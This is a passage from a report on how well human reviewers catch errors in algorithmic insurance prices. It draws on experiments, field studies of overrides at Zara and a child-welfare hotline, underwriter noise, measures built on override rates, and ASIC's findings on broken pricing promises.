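On ordinary apartments, people who had the model made smaller errors than the control group, but they would have done better by accepting its price without adjustment. An insurer that asks people to adjust every price could therefore lose accuracy on sound quotes while gaining some on faulty ones.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. To test this, they told some of the 800 participants in the last experiment, in red text, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants' estimates were about a third of a standard deviation further from the model's inflated price than the other participants' estimates, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

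This is a good reason for insurers to flag the specific odd answer, such as a mileage of 80,000, instead of showing the reviewer the whole tariff. But the message appeared only on apartments that the model had badly overpriced, whereas in the earlier insurance example, even the strict check was right about only 26% of the quotes it flagged. Reviewers might learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

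The experiments also do not show what share of people noticed the fault. The three-bathroom apartment was invented and had no true price, so the researchers could measure only how far people moved from the model's estimate. Most people know that a one-bedroom apartment rarely has three bathrooms, but fewer can tell whether an age factor should be 1.25 or 1.52.

### Wrong data and wrong logic

The FCA published the nearest thing to a follow-up in February 2025. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 British adults to judge five credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Two were correct. The other three were refusals that the researchers considered wrong, each for a different reason:

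- The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- The algorithm relied only on debt collection accounts and ignored favourable facts, such as an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Participants imagined being the applicant. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for each correct answer. Four groups received different explanations. The simplest explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but did not explain how the algorithm used this data. The table gives the share of each group that challenged each wrong decision. Some figures may be off by one percentage point because of rounding.

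| | All the data | Factors used and their importance | Factors, averages and sources | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data input | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factors ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

The fullest explanation reduced detection of the two faults in the logic by 18 and 20 percentage points compared with the plainest one. Showing people the exact rule accounted for 12 and 5 of those points, since the last two groups differed only in whether they saw it. Yet people who were told more about the logic felt more confident. They were also more likely to be able to name the algorithm's most important factor: 83–85% could, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data.

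Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule start checking whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, but the danger is real for an insurer. A reviewer who sees a base frequency of 0.05 and factors of 1.52 and 1.28 can multiply them, get the engine's answer and approve the price, even though the age factor should be 1.25.

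The 92% for wrong data is probably close to the best an insurer could hope for. Participants had the applicant's true details, were told to treat them as correct, and only had to compare two sets of data. A reviewer of the £835 quote can make that comparison only if the insurer has obtained the odometer record.

The results for faulty logic are harder to interpret because Belton and colleagues called these refusals wrong when they did not match the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment. Someone who thinks debt collection is a good enough reason to refuse a loan, even to a person earning £180,000, may simply disagree with the researchers. An underwriter faces the same difficulty with a badly fitted model, whose prices can be wrong without contradicting anything on the screen.

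Participants who saw only the data also challenged about 5% of the correct decisions. Suppose an insurer's reviewers perform as the participants did on the strict check's daily flags, 70 faulty quotes and 200 sound ones. If they detect 92% of the faulty quotes, they correct 64 and wrongly change about ten sound ones, but if they detect 51%, they correct only 36. The strict check misses another 30 faulty quotes a day, so the whole process corrects either 64 or 36 of the day's 100 faults.

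Beck and colleagues found a similar gap between simple and conceptual errors in a different task. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures. The researchers had written the figures themselves but presented them as an AI system's readings of tables in company reports. Participants saw ten tables, and the analysis used the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

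Participants corrected 82% of errors in which digits had changed and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong cell of the table. They corrected only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules, although the rules were on every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure when seeing why it was correct required knowledge of how companies account for electricity.

Comparing a customer's mileage with a certificate resembles the first of these tasks, while working out whether two discounts may apply to the same policy is more like the third. An insurer that tests its reviewers only on typing errors will therefore overestimate how well they catch faults in commercial rules.

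### Professionals who review AI outputs

An experiment on teachers, who mark work for a living, helps to show whether expertise protects against accepting a wrong output. For *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece with an average of about 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which the experiment attributed to either a colleague or an AI system, and then gave their own mark.

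The exercise had five parts, and the teacher had a list showing which ones the student had answered correctly. Four were correct in the harsh version, making the fair mark 8, and one was correct in the lenient version, making it 2. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark, on average.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI's | Adjusted difference |
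|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30, significant |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11, not significant |

The paper's main result is that the AI label increased the error by 22% when the mark was too harsh, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. The simple difference between the averages is smaller, at 0.20 points or 14%. For lenient marks, the uncertainty runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, so the label could have had a sizeable effect in either direction.

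The size of the errors under both labels matters at least as much for an insurer. The proposed mark was wrong by three points, and the list made the fair mark easy to work out, yet teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points away from the fair one. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points, so most of the error did not come from the label. Some of it may reflect real differences in how teachers mark.

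Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect of the AI label to teachers' belief in the grader's ability. That explanation is uncertain because they asked about ability only after the teachers had marked the work, and teachers generally rated the AI as less able than a colleague. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between some of these groups and other teachers could be due to chance.

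If reviewers treated prices as the teachers treated marks, they would be more likely to accept an overcharge from software than from a colleague, with no clear difference for undercharges. The analogy is imperfect because an underwriter has commercial reasons to care about a price that is too low, while a teacher has no comparable stake in a lenient mark.

Loan specialists do a job much closer to underwriting, and in one experiment they trusted the software too little. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each made 50 decisions on simplified versions of real loan applications. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving a borrower who had repaid on time or refusing one who had not.

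| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's estimated probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been correct 66% of the time, and following the AI would have been correct 82% of the time. Specialists were 4 points more accurate when they saw a plain yes or no, with the cutoff at 50%, than when they saw the full probability, and they decided about three seconds faster. But they still gave too much weight to their own reading of the application, which added nothing useful to the AI's estimate because the AI had the same information and more.

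This experiment measures how well people use good advice rather than how well they catch faults, because when the AI was wrong about a borrower, the application rarely contained anything that would have revealed the error. A simpler signal that makes people more likely to follow sound advice could also make them more likely to accept a faulty price. If an insurer's screen shows a green light next to the £835 quote because two models agree, but both used the wrong mileage, the reviewer will probably release the quote more quickly.

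### Explanations

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments and reports that explanations of AI outputs often failed to help people rely on AI only when it was right. In some experiments, simply including an explanation increased trust, even if the explanation was poor. There were exceptions in which explanations led to more appropriate reliance.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied explanations that highlight the features behind a recommendation. These explanations changed how fair people thought the AI was, and therefore how often they followed it, but did not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted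 gender instead of features relevant to the task. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

An insurer's reviewers could make the same mistake. If the screen lists the customer's postcode as a large contributor to the price, a reviewer who suspects unfair treatment may lower a sound price. A wrong mileage may attract less suspicion because it looks like a legitimate reason for a high price. The SHAP values that validators use also show how much each input contributed to the price.

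*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants thought aloud while making predictions with an AI system. Explanations based on features made them rely more on the AI when it was wrong, while explanations based on examples led to better decisions. It might therefore help for an insurer to show a reviewer several similar customers and their prices, but the insurer should not use the answer in doubt to choose those customers.

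Goulas and colleagues have registered a further trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether explanations and information about context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

### When almost every price is right

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in insurance. Three of the five credit decisions, four of the seven emissions figures that counted, and every mark the teachers saw were wrong. In the first apartment experiment, the model made a large planted error on two of twelve apartments. In the insurance example, 100 of 200,000 daily quotes are faulty, or one in 2,000.

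Rare errors make vigilance difficult for two reasons. One is that attention fades when nothing happens. The other affects even a reviewer who stays fully alert, because the same evidence justifies less suspicion when faults are rare. Suppose something about a price strikes the reviewer as odd, and this happens with 80% of faulty prices and 10% of sound ones. The chance that an odd-looking price is really faulty then depends on how many faulty prices reach the reviewer:

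| Prices the reviewer sees | Share that are faulty | Chance that an odd-looking price is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment with half the outputs wrong | 50% | 89% |
| Quotes flagged by the strict check | 26% | 74% |
| Quotes flagged by the loose check | 4.3% | 26% |
| All quotes | 0.05% | 0.4% |

A reviewer who sees every quote would be right to release nearly all the odd-looking ones without further work, but would also release most of the faulty ones. A more precise check therefore reduces the workload and also gives reviewers a good reason to act on their doubts.

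None of these experiments measured how detection changes over weeks in which faults are rare. Beck and colleagues came closest by making the first three AI figures either all correct or all wrong, which had no clear effect on the results for the next seven. But a run of three correct figures is much shorter than an underwriter would see in a month. The 92% and 82% detection rates are therefore probably too high for a reviewer who rarely sees a fault, but it is not known by how much.

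### Remedies and their measured effects

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that names the unusual feature | Apartment prices | Estimates about a third of a standard deviation further from the wrong price |
| Judging before seeing the output | Apartment prices | Seeing the coefficients no longer reduced corrections |
| Judging before seeing the output | Loan applications | No systematic difference |
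| Yes-or-no signal instead of a probability | Loan applications | 4 points more correct decisions |
| Bonus for the most accurate 10% | Emissions figures | No clear effect |
| Letting people reject a figure without correcting it | Emissions figures | More errors caught, but more sound figures rejected |

The evidence that reviewers do better if they make their own estimate before seeing the model's is weaker than it looks. In the third apartment experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. Afterwards, those who saw its coefficients corrected its prices for the unusual apartments as much as those who did not. But everyone in that experiment estimated first, so the improvement shows up only in comparison with the earlier experiments, which also had a longer practice phase and displayed different information. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomised whether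 specialists gave an early estimate. In 90% of cases, specialists gave one estimate before seeing the second piece of information, usually the AI's signal, and another after it. In the other 10%, they gave only the final estimate, and this made no systematic difference to their decisions.

For an insurer, judging first would mean hiding the £835 until the underwriter has written down a figure. If the 80,000 miles on the form is wrong, the underwriter will also write down a high figure. The method can protect against anchoring on a price produced by a wrong factor or a misapplied discount, provided the underwriter knows the tariff well enough to estimate a price unaided.

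The last remedy in the table concerns the effort of rejecting a figure. When people had to enter the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer. They missed more real errors but made fewer unnecessary corrections, and overall accuracy was 68% instead of 66%. Insurers' systems may well require a replacement price and a written reason before accepting an override. Since missing a fault and questioning a sound price have different consequences, an insurer could let reviewers flag a price with one click and leave the correction to someone else.

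Participants who viewed AI and automation less favourably caught more of the wrong emissions figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so it does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

None of these experiments measured whether planting test errors among real cases keeps reviewers alert. An insurer could still use planted errors to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, which it cannot otherwise know. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for that kind of error is probably between 61% and 79%. The insurer should plant different kinds of error and report each separately, because an average would hide a gap like the one between 82% and 31% in the emissions task. It must also make sure that no customer receives a planted price.

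### Would an underwriter do better?

Recent experiments on underwriting mostly test the software. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes an AI agent that recommends whether to accept a commercial risk and a second agent that checks the recommendation for mistakes. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) measures how often leading models misuse their tools, give uncertain answers or invent facts. Neither paper tests whether an underwriter or actuary would notice the errors that remain.

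Insurers can fairly reply that their staff have advantages over people recruited online for a few pounds. An underwriter can phone the customer, ask a colleague or look up an old policy, and may spend days on a large commercial risk. The loan specialists could do none of this, and they saw only a few figures and took about 43 seconds over each decision in the best condition. The teachers reviewed a single imaginary exercise, and no student would receive the mark. Goulas and colleagues accept that the uncertainty, time pressure and tiredness of real marking could either increase or reduce people's reliance on AI.

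Experience alone is a weaker defence against wrong outputs. The teachers were very experienced and also had a list that revealed the answer. Without AI, less experienced loan specialists did worse than their more experienced colleagues, but they improved more with it.

In the emissions task, participants who spent longer overall caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on each screen whether their answer was right or wrong, so monitoring review times would not have identified their mistakes.

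Giving reviewers better information probably matters most. If the odometer record is on the screen, they can check the £835 quote by comparing two numbers, and more than nine in ten of the FCA's participants got that kind of task right.

Feedback is useful only if it shows whether the price was right, and claims rarely show this for a single policy. A driver with an expected 0.08 claims a year has a 92% chance of a year without a claim. With the wrong mileage, the prediction is 0.152 claims, which implies an 86% chance. The underwriter therefore learns almost nothing from a claim-free year about whether releasing the quote was a mistake. Phoning to check the mileage gives a clear answer the same day, and an insurer that records these answers can show each reviewer which suspicions were justified.

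## Studies of people overriding algorithms at work

Field studies are a better guide than experiments to what reviewers do, because staff at work handle real cases for months and have to answer for the results, while people in an experiment judge imaginary cases for an hour or so. But field researchers rarely know which of an algorithm's outputs were wrong. When a manager rejects a recommended price, they usually can't tell from the records whether the manager corrected an error or replaced a sound price with a worse one.

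### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to tell the two apart. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about suspected neglect or abuse need an investigation. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 that software calculated from public records about the people involved. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the software flagged the case, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

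Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. The data cover 11,802 cases and run to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Staff compensated well for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices mostly proved justified. More than half of the investigated cases with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

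The evidence on scores that were too high is much weaker. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that the software had flagged by mistake. In a second paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 mistaken flags in a slightly different sample. With so few cases, the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Staff also seemed more likely to investigate the mistakenly flagged cases than similar ones without a flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Neither difference was statistically significant by the paper's standard, but both suggest that requiring a supervisor's approval made staff more likely to follow a wrong flag.

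The fault also did not affect scores at random. Families whose scores came out too low may have been at higher risk in ways that staff would have noticed without any score, so staff could have made the right decision without realising the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if the software had displayed the data behind each score. An insurer needs its reviewers to report faults as well as correct individual cases, because a wrong age factor will keep producing wrong prices until somebody fixes it.

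People sometimes catch overestimates more easily than underestimates. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low.

Hotline staff had two sources of information that an insurer's reviewer often lacks. They had heard or read the caller's account, which the software never received, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. Many had also made these decisions for years without a score. A reviewer of the £835 motor quote would need the odometer record and permission to phone the driver to have similar information. An underwriter pricing cover for a factory usually has comparable sources already.

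De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined after the software arrived would do as well as those who had learned to decide without it. Motor insurers should ask the same question, because few of their younger underwriters will ever have priced a private car by hand.

### When overriding a price pays

Zara, the Spanish clothing retailer, introduced software that recommends price cuts during clearance sales. One manager for each country, supported by a small committee, made the final decision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined what these managers did in the winter sale of 2010:

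| | Zara owned the stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 34 | 22 |
| Manager followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Manager set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Manager set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The override rates were therefore 39% and about 54%. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. They had previously cut prices whenever stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, but the software maximised revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Where Zara owned the stores, managers were more likely to depart from a recommendation, and departed further from it, the longer the stock would last. Their pay rose with revenue, so the most likely explanation is an old habit rather than a conflict of interest.

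These overrides probably cost Zara money. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% compared with the old way of setting prices, though this figure does not measure the loss from each override. Zara later displayed the revenue measure that the software was maximising, and then added a reference value to make it easier to interpret. After both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that overall revenue rose too.

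Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, studied a car lender whose head office set a price list and let local sales staff negotiate each loan. They estimate that the staff's adjustments raised profits by about 11%, and that a central system using data to optimise prices could have raised them by up to another 20%, to about £133 for every £100 earned under the price list alone. The estimate for the central system comes from a model of what customers would have done, so it is less certain than the pilot result at Zara.

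Phillips explains in Columbia Business School's *Dealing Data* that negotiation adds a lot when the original prices are crude, and much less when the company has set them well. A study of Canadian car loans, described in Smith School of Business' *What Car Loans Can Teach Us About AI*, similarly found that models judged customers' sensitivity to price better than sales staff did, as long as the lender had rich data on its customers. A motor insurer with hundreds of rating factors and millions of past quotes is closer to the lender with rich data, so its underwriters are unlikely to improve ordinary prices by adjusting them. They should concentrate on prices that something specific suggests are wrong.

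A profitable override can still produce an unsound price. Sales staff may earn more by charging extra to customers who don't negotiate, whatever the cost of lending to them. Several American banks removed car dealers' discretion over interest rates to protect customers from possible discrimination. Jiang, Wei and colleagues found that rates then fell for customers with low credit scores and rose for those with high scores. Yet the banks lost market share among low-score customers, despite offering them lower rates, and gained it among high-score customers. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that dealers strongly influence which loan a customer takes. An insurer that sells through brokers could see a similar response if it stopped them from adjusting prices.

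Hotel managers, by contrast, often do not get round to changing a price. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, studied bookings at medium-sized European hotels whose managers received recommendations they were free to ignore. The managers changed prices with a delay. PLUS's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, which summarises the researchers' later work, attributes the difficulty to the large number of recommendations.

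Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026) argue in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* that because changing prices takes effort, there is a reason to bias the software's recommendations. Suppose a room costs €100, the best price is €110, and the manager ignores any suggested change below €15. The manager would ignore a recommendation of €110 but accept one of €115, which would leave the price €5 from the best one instead of €10. But a manager who follows every recommendation would then charge too much. An insurer that tunes its model to compensate for reluctant underwriters runs the same risk when a more compliant underwriter takes over.

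### How much underwriters disagree

Many of these comparisons treat either the model's price or the person's as the standard. An audit of insurance underwriters shows how unreliable the person's price can be. It is described in *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variation between people who judge the same case.

About 50 underwriters at one insurance company read realistic cases and put a price on each, as Kahneman recalls in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The cases involved insuring financial firms against fraud, which was these underwriters' speciality. To measure disagreement, the researchers took pairs of underwriters and calculated

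difference between the two prices / average of the two prices

*How noisy is your company*, published by strategy+business, reports a median result of 55%. Claims staff who set payouts for identical claims differed by 43%. When 828 executives from various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, their median answer was 10%.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* illustrates the 55% figure with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same risk. The higher quote is 76% above the lower one, the same gap as between £475 and £835 in the motor example. A tenfold error in mileage therefore changed the price by no more than the typical difference between two of these specialists' quotes.

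This makes it hard to test a model's price against one underwriter's opinion. Suppose the logarithms of underwriters' prices are normally distributed around the logarithm of the sound price. A median difference of 55% then implies a standard deviation of about 0.59 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.15 for the reference model in the earlier example. About one in six of these underwriters would independently charge more than £835 for a risk whose sound price is £475. An underwriter who replaced every price more than a quarter above or a fifth below their own estimate would replace about 70% of sound prices.

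Nor do the errors cancel out across a portfolio, since the policies the insurer wins are mostly the underpriced ones.

If the underwriters judge independently, the average of 16 such estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, as good as the reference model. Getting 16 estimates for every motor policy would be too expensive, but an insurer could do it for a few dozen test cases a year. Estimates probably vary less in motor insurance, where underwriters work from a common tariff. The audit covered a single company and a specialised type of insurance, and it did not test how underwriters respond to a model's price.

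Averaging does not correct mistakes that underwriters share. In *Behavioral Professionals*, Rubinstein (2023) studied one of the largest commercial motor insurers in Israel, where analysts graded each expiring policy and underwriters dealt with the customers. As a percentage of a truck's value, the cost of claims rose by more than three points over the truck's first seven years, while the premium rose by less than half a point. The insurer made money on new trucks and lost money on old ones. Bargaining with owners of large fleets could explain part of this, but the pattern was similar for customers without a fleet.

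The analysts also reacted too strongly to recent claims and often recommended refusing full cover instead of raising the price. Rubinstein sent invented applications to competitors and found similar pricing patterns, so comparing prices with other insurers would not have exposed the mistake. The company's results would not have exposed it either, because the company earned a healthy profit of about 16% of premiums on trucks. After Rubinstein told the managers his findings about vehicle age, premiums rose moderately.

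When an underwriter and a model disagree, the model may be wrong, the underwriter may have judged the case differently than they would on another day, or the underwriter may share a mistaken belief with the whole profession. Only further evidence about the customer or the claims can show which explanation is correct.

### What an override rate leaves out

Research from 2025 and 2026 seems to include no field studies that measure how often underwriters override a pricing model and with what results. Recent papers mostly propose systems that allow overrides. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, for example, underwriters can override any recommendation.

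*Governing the Edge* (2026) describes when a system of software agents that assess commercial risks should refer a case to an underwriter. The system combines a score within agents (weight 0.40), a score between agents (0.35) and a governance score (0.25), and refers the case if the total is below 0.80. If the first and last scores are perfect, the score between agents can fall to 0.43 before the system refers the case under this rule. The test used 20 invented scenarios, far too few to show how often real faults would get through.

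Insurers that want to know how their own reviewers perform will have to measure it. Regulators have begun to take an interest in override rates, but the rate by itself is almost uninterpretable. It combines three unknown quantities:

override rate = f × c + (1 − f) × w

where f is the share of prices that are faulty, c is the share of faulty prices that reviewers change, and w is the share of sound prices they change. These invented examples each involve 10,000 reviewed prices:

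| | Faulty prices | Faulty prices changed | Sound prices changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, alert reviewer | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Bad model, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Bad model, alert reviewer | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Good model, distrustful reviewer | 50 | 25 | 975 | 10% |

In the second row, 980 faulty prices reach customers, although the override rate is the same as in the first. A high override rate is no more reassuring. Zara's managers rejected 39% to 54% of recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite an electronics company whose experts were still overriding its stock-control software more than 80% of the time after a year.

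Setting a target for the override rate would make matters worse. Reviewers can always find prices to change if they must override at least 2%, and they will let doubtful prices through if they must stay below 2%.

It can also be unclear why a manager accepted a price or left it unchanged. At Zara, the researchers could not tell whether a manager had trusted the recommendation or had already planned to set that price. In the hotels, a manager who left a price unchanged might have disagreed with the recommendation or been busy. An insurer should therefore record whether the reviewer opened the case and, for a random sample, ask for the reviewer's own price before showing the model's. It should also record the size of each change and the reason for it. *Sales Force Behavior, Pricing Information, and Pricing Decisions* describes salespeople at a grocery distributor as first deciding whether to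 change a price and then by how much, and a reviewer may be good at one of these decisions but not the other.

The most useful addition is a second check on a sample of both overridden and accepted prices. Suppose reviewers handle 5,000 flagged quotes in a month, changing 1,000 and accepting 4,000. Another team verifies the customers' data and recalculates the price for 200 from each group. It finds that 160 of the overridden prices were faulty (80%), as were 20 of the accepted ones (10%). Applied to all the quotes, these shares give

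faults caught = 0.80 × 1,000 = 800
faults missed = 0.10 × 4,000 = 400

The reviewers caught about two-thirds of the faults. Only 10% of the prices they accepted were faulty, but they accepted so many that these made up the remaining third. Allowing for sampling error among accepted prices, the catch rate is probably between 58% and 78%. This calculation covers only quotes that reached a reviewer, so the insurer also needs to check some that the software never flagged.

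Claims provide a slower test of underwriters' discounts. If underwriters cut prices by 20% for firms they consider safer than the model suggests, those firms' claims should be about 20% below the model's prediction. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for monitoring claims, the insurer needs about 196 predicted claims to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. If claims match the model's prediction instead, the underwriters have been undercharging those firms.

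An insurer sees claims only if the customer buys, just as the county in the hotline study learned whether a family needed services only if staff investigated. For commercial discounts, the insurer can reduce this problem by randomly refusing a small share of the discounts that underwriters propose, then comparing sales and profit. It should not randomly refuse corrections to suspected faults, because it would knowingly give some customers a wrong price.

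Planted errors, which measure the catch rate, also make the override rate more informative. If the insurer plants some sound prices too, it learns both c and w, and can rearrange the formula to estimate how many real prices are faulty:

f = (override rate − w) / (c − w)

Suppose reviewers change 70% of planted faults and 1% of planted sound prices, and override 2% of real prices. The estimated share of faulty prices is then 0.01 / 0.69, or 1.4%. Among 10,000 real prices, about 145 would be faulty. Reviewers would correct about 101 of these and miss 44, and would also change about 99 sound prices.

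The estimate is reliable only if planted faults are as easy to spot as real ones. If the real ones are harder to spot, more of the model's prices are faulty than estimated. Faults that reviewers, customers and analysts have already found are therefore the best source of new test cases.

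## Pricing failures at insurers and how they came to light

Insurers rarely publish the pricing faults they find, so most public evidence comes from regulators and courts. One of the fullest records comes from Australia. In October 2021 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates insurers' treatment of customers, told insurers to compare the prices they had charged with the discounts they had promised. According to ASIC's *When the price is not right* (2023), 11 insurers were repaying more than A$815 million to 5.6 million customers with 6.5 million policies. That is about A$125 per policy, including interest and taxes.

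### A review that the regulator had to order

ASIC had warned insurers about undelivered discounts in 2013, 2015 and 2017, but they kept reporting new cases. In 2021 it wrote to 11 insurers, which together had 68% of the Australian market. Each had to put a senior executive in charge of a review, and the executive then confirmed in writing that the review was satisfactory. The insurers tested 2,000 pricing promises, such as discounts for making no claims or holding several policies, on more than 500 products. They also examined over 300,000 documents, partly because some insurers had no central list of their promises.

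The A$815 million total covers every failure these insurers had reported since January 2018, not only those the reviews uncovered. ASIC (2021) listed about A$418 million of repayments that were complete or under way when it called for the reviews.

| Insurer | Repayments listed in October 2021 | Estimate in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Australia Group (two companies) | A$377m | A$447m |
| RACQ | A$3m | A$222m |
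| QBE | A$15m | A$90m |
| AAI (part of Suncorp) | A$8m | A$20m |
| Westpac General (now part of Allianz) | A$13m | A$13m |
| Five others | A$1m | A$23m |

RACQ, a Queensland insurer owned by a motoring club, accounts for more than half of the increase, and QBE's estimate grew sixfold. Some of the growth may come from better estimates of faults the insurers already knew about. The regulator, ASIC, argues in *General insurers to repay consumers $815 million for broken pricing promises* (2023) that insurers searched thoroughly only after it directed them to. The figures for RACQ and QBE fit that argument, but Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest general insurer, had already reported most of its share.

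ASIC also measured how long failures had lasted before insurers identified them. The 11 insurers reported more than 600 suspected failures between October 2021 and April 2023. In the 423 cases with usable dates, insurers took a median of 52 days to identify the failure, and they identified 360 within a year.

The short median is misleading because it gives a two-week slip the same weight as a fault that overcharged people for years. The 35 longest-running faults each lasted more than five years, which adds up to at least 175 years of wrong prices, compared with at most 100 years for the 360 faults found within a year. The true picture is probably worse, because these figures exclude another 181 reports that lacked a date and any faults that insurers have not yet found.

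### How the prices went wrong

Price floors, though intended as a safeguard, caused at least A$379 million of the refunds, nearly half the total. In ASIC's example, a policy costs A$100 before discounts, the insurer promises 10% off, and its floor is A$95. If the software applies the discount first, the price falls to A$90 and the floor raises it to A$95, so the customer gets half the promised discount. If the software applies the floor first, the customer pays A$90. Six of the 11 insurers found that floors had reduced promised discounts, a risk ASIC had described in 2015.

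Some insurers also miscalculated the price when one discount was a fixed sum and another a percentage. On a premium of A$1,000, taking off A$50 and then 10% gives A$855, while taking off 10% first gives A$850. Some advertised discounts of "up to" a maximum that was mathematically impossible to reach. One insurer avoided such failures by never offering a joint discount on home and car insurance, because it knew its systems could not deliver one. Some insurers also add random variation to their prices to stop outsiders from copying them, so a tester who recalculates a price needs to know the random factor.

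Poor data made the faults hard to find. One insurer tried to recalculate a sample of past home insurance prices and matched only 60% of them. It blamed data quality, unclear historical discount rates, overrides and rounding. With so many mismatches, a tester cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from a wrong price or a missing record. Several insurers had no tool for recalculating old prices and had to build one during the review.

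Another insurer had used its override function to apply some discounts. Of 13.5 million overrides in the data, about 12.5 million had no recorded reason, so the reviewer could not check whether they were correct. The insurer mostly made these overrides to enter discounts into an awkward system, not because a person had judged the model wrong.

The people who could have noticed pricing failures often saw only part of the process. At one insurer, the legal team was supposed to approve marketing material that contained pricing promises, but nobody had clearly written this down, and business teams consulted the lawyers only when they already saw a problem. Staff at some insurers updated policy documents many times over the years without noticing that the documents promised a discount the insurer had never meant to give. One insurer reported that call centre staff at its outside distributors were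 checking the quality of their own work.

Customers were no better able to detect pricing failures. Eight of the 11 insurers found that their own employees or associates had probably missed discounts they were entitled to. If people who work for an insurer do not notice that they are paying too much, other customers are unlikely to notice either. ASIC concluded that complaints cannot replace controls designed to find faults.

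While reviewing calls, one insurer found that its systems had not applied some multi-policy discount codes to home insurance. It investigated further and estimated that the fault had cost customers A$3.4 million.

Westpac's insurance business mistakenly sold more than 7,000 customers two or more policies for the same property at the same time. The customers received A$11 million in compensation, and a court ordered Westpac to pay a penalty of A$15 million. A search for duplicate addresses would have found many of these policies without any statistical model.

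### Insurance Australia Limited and the hidden limit

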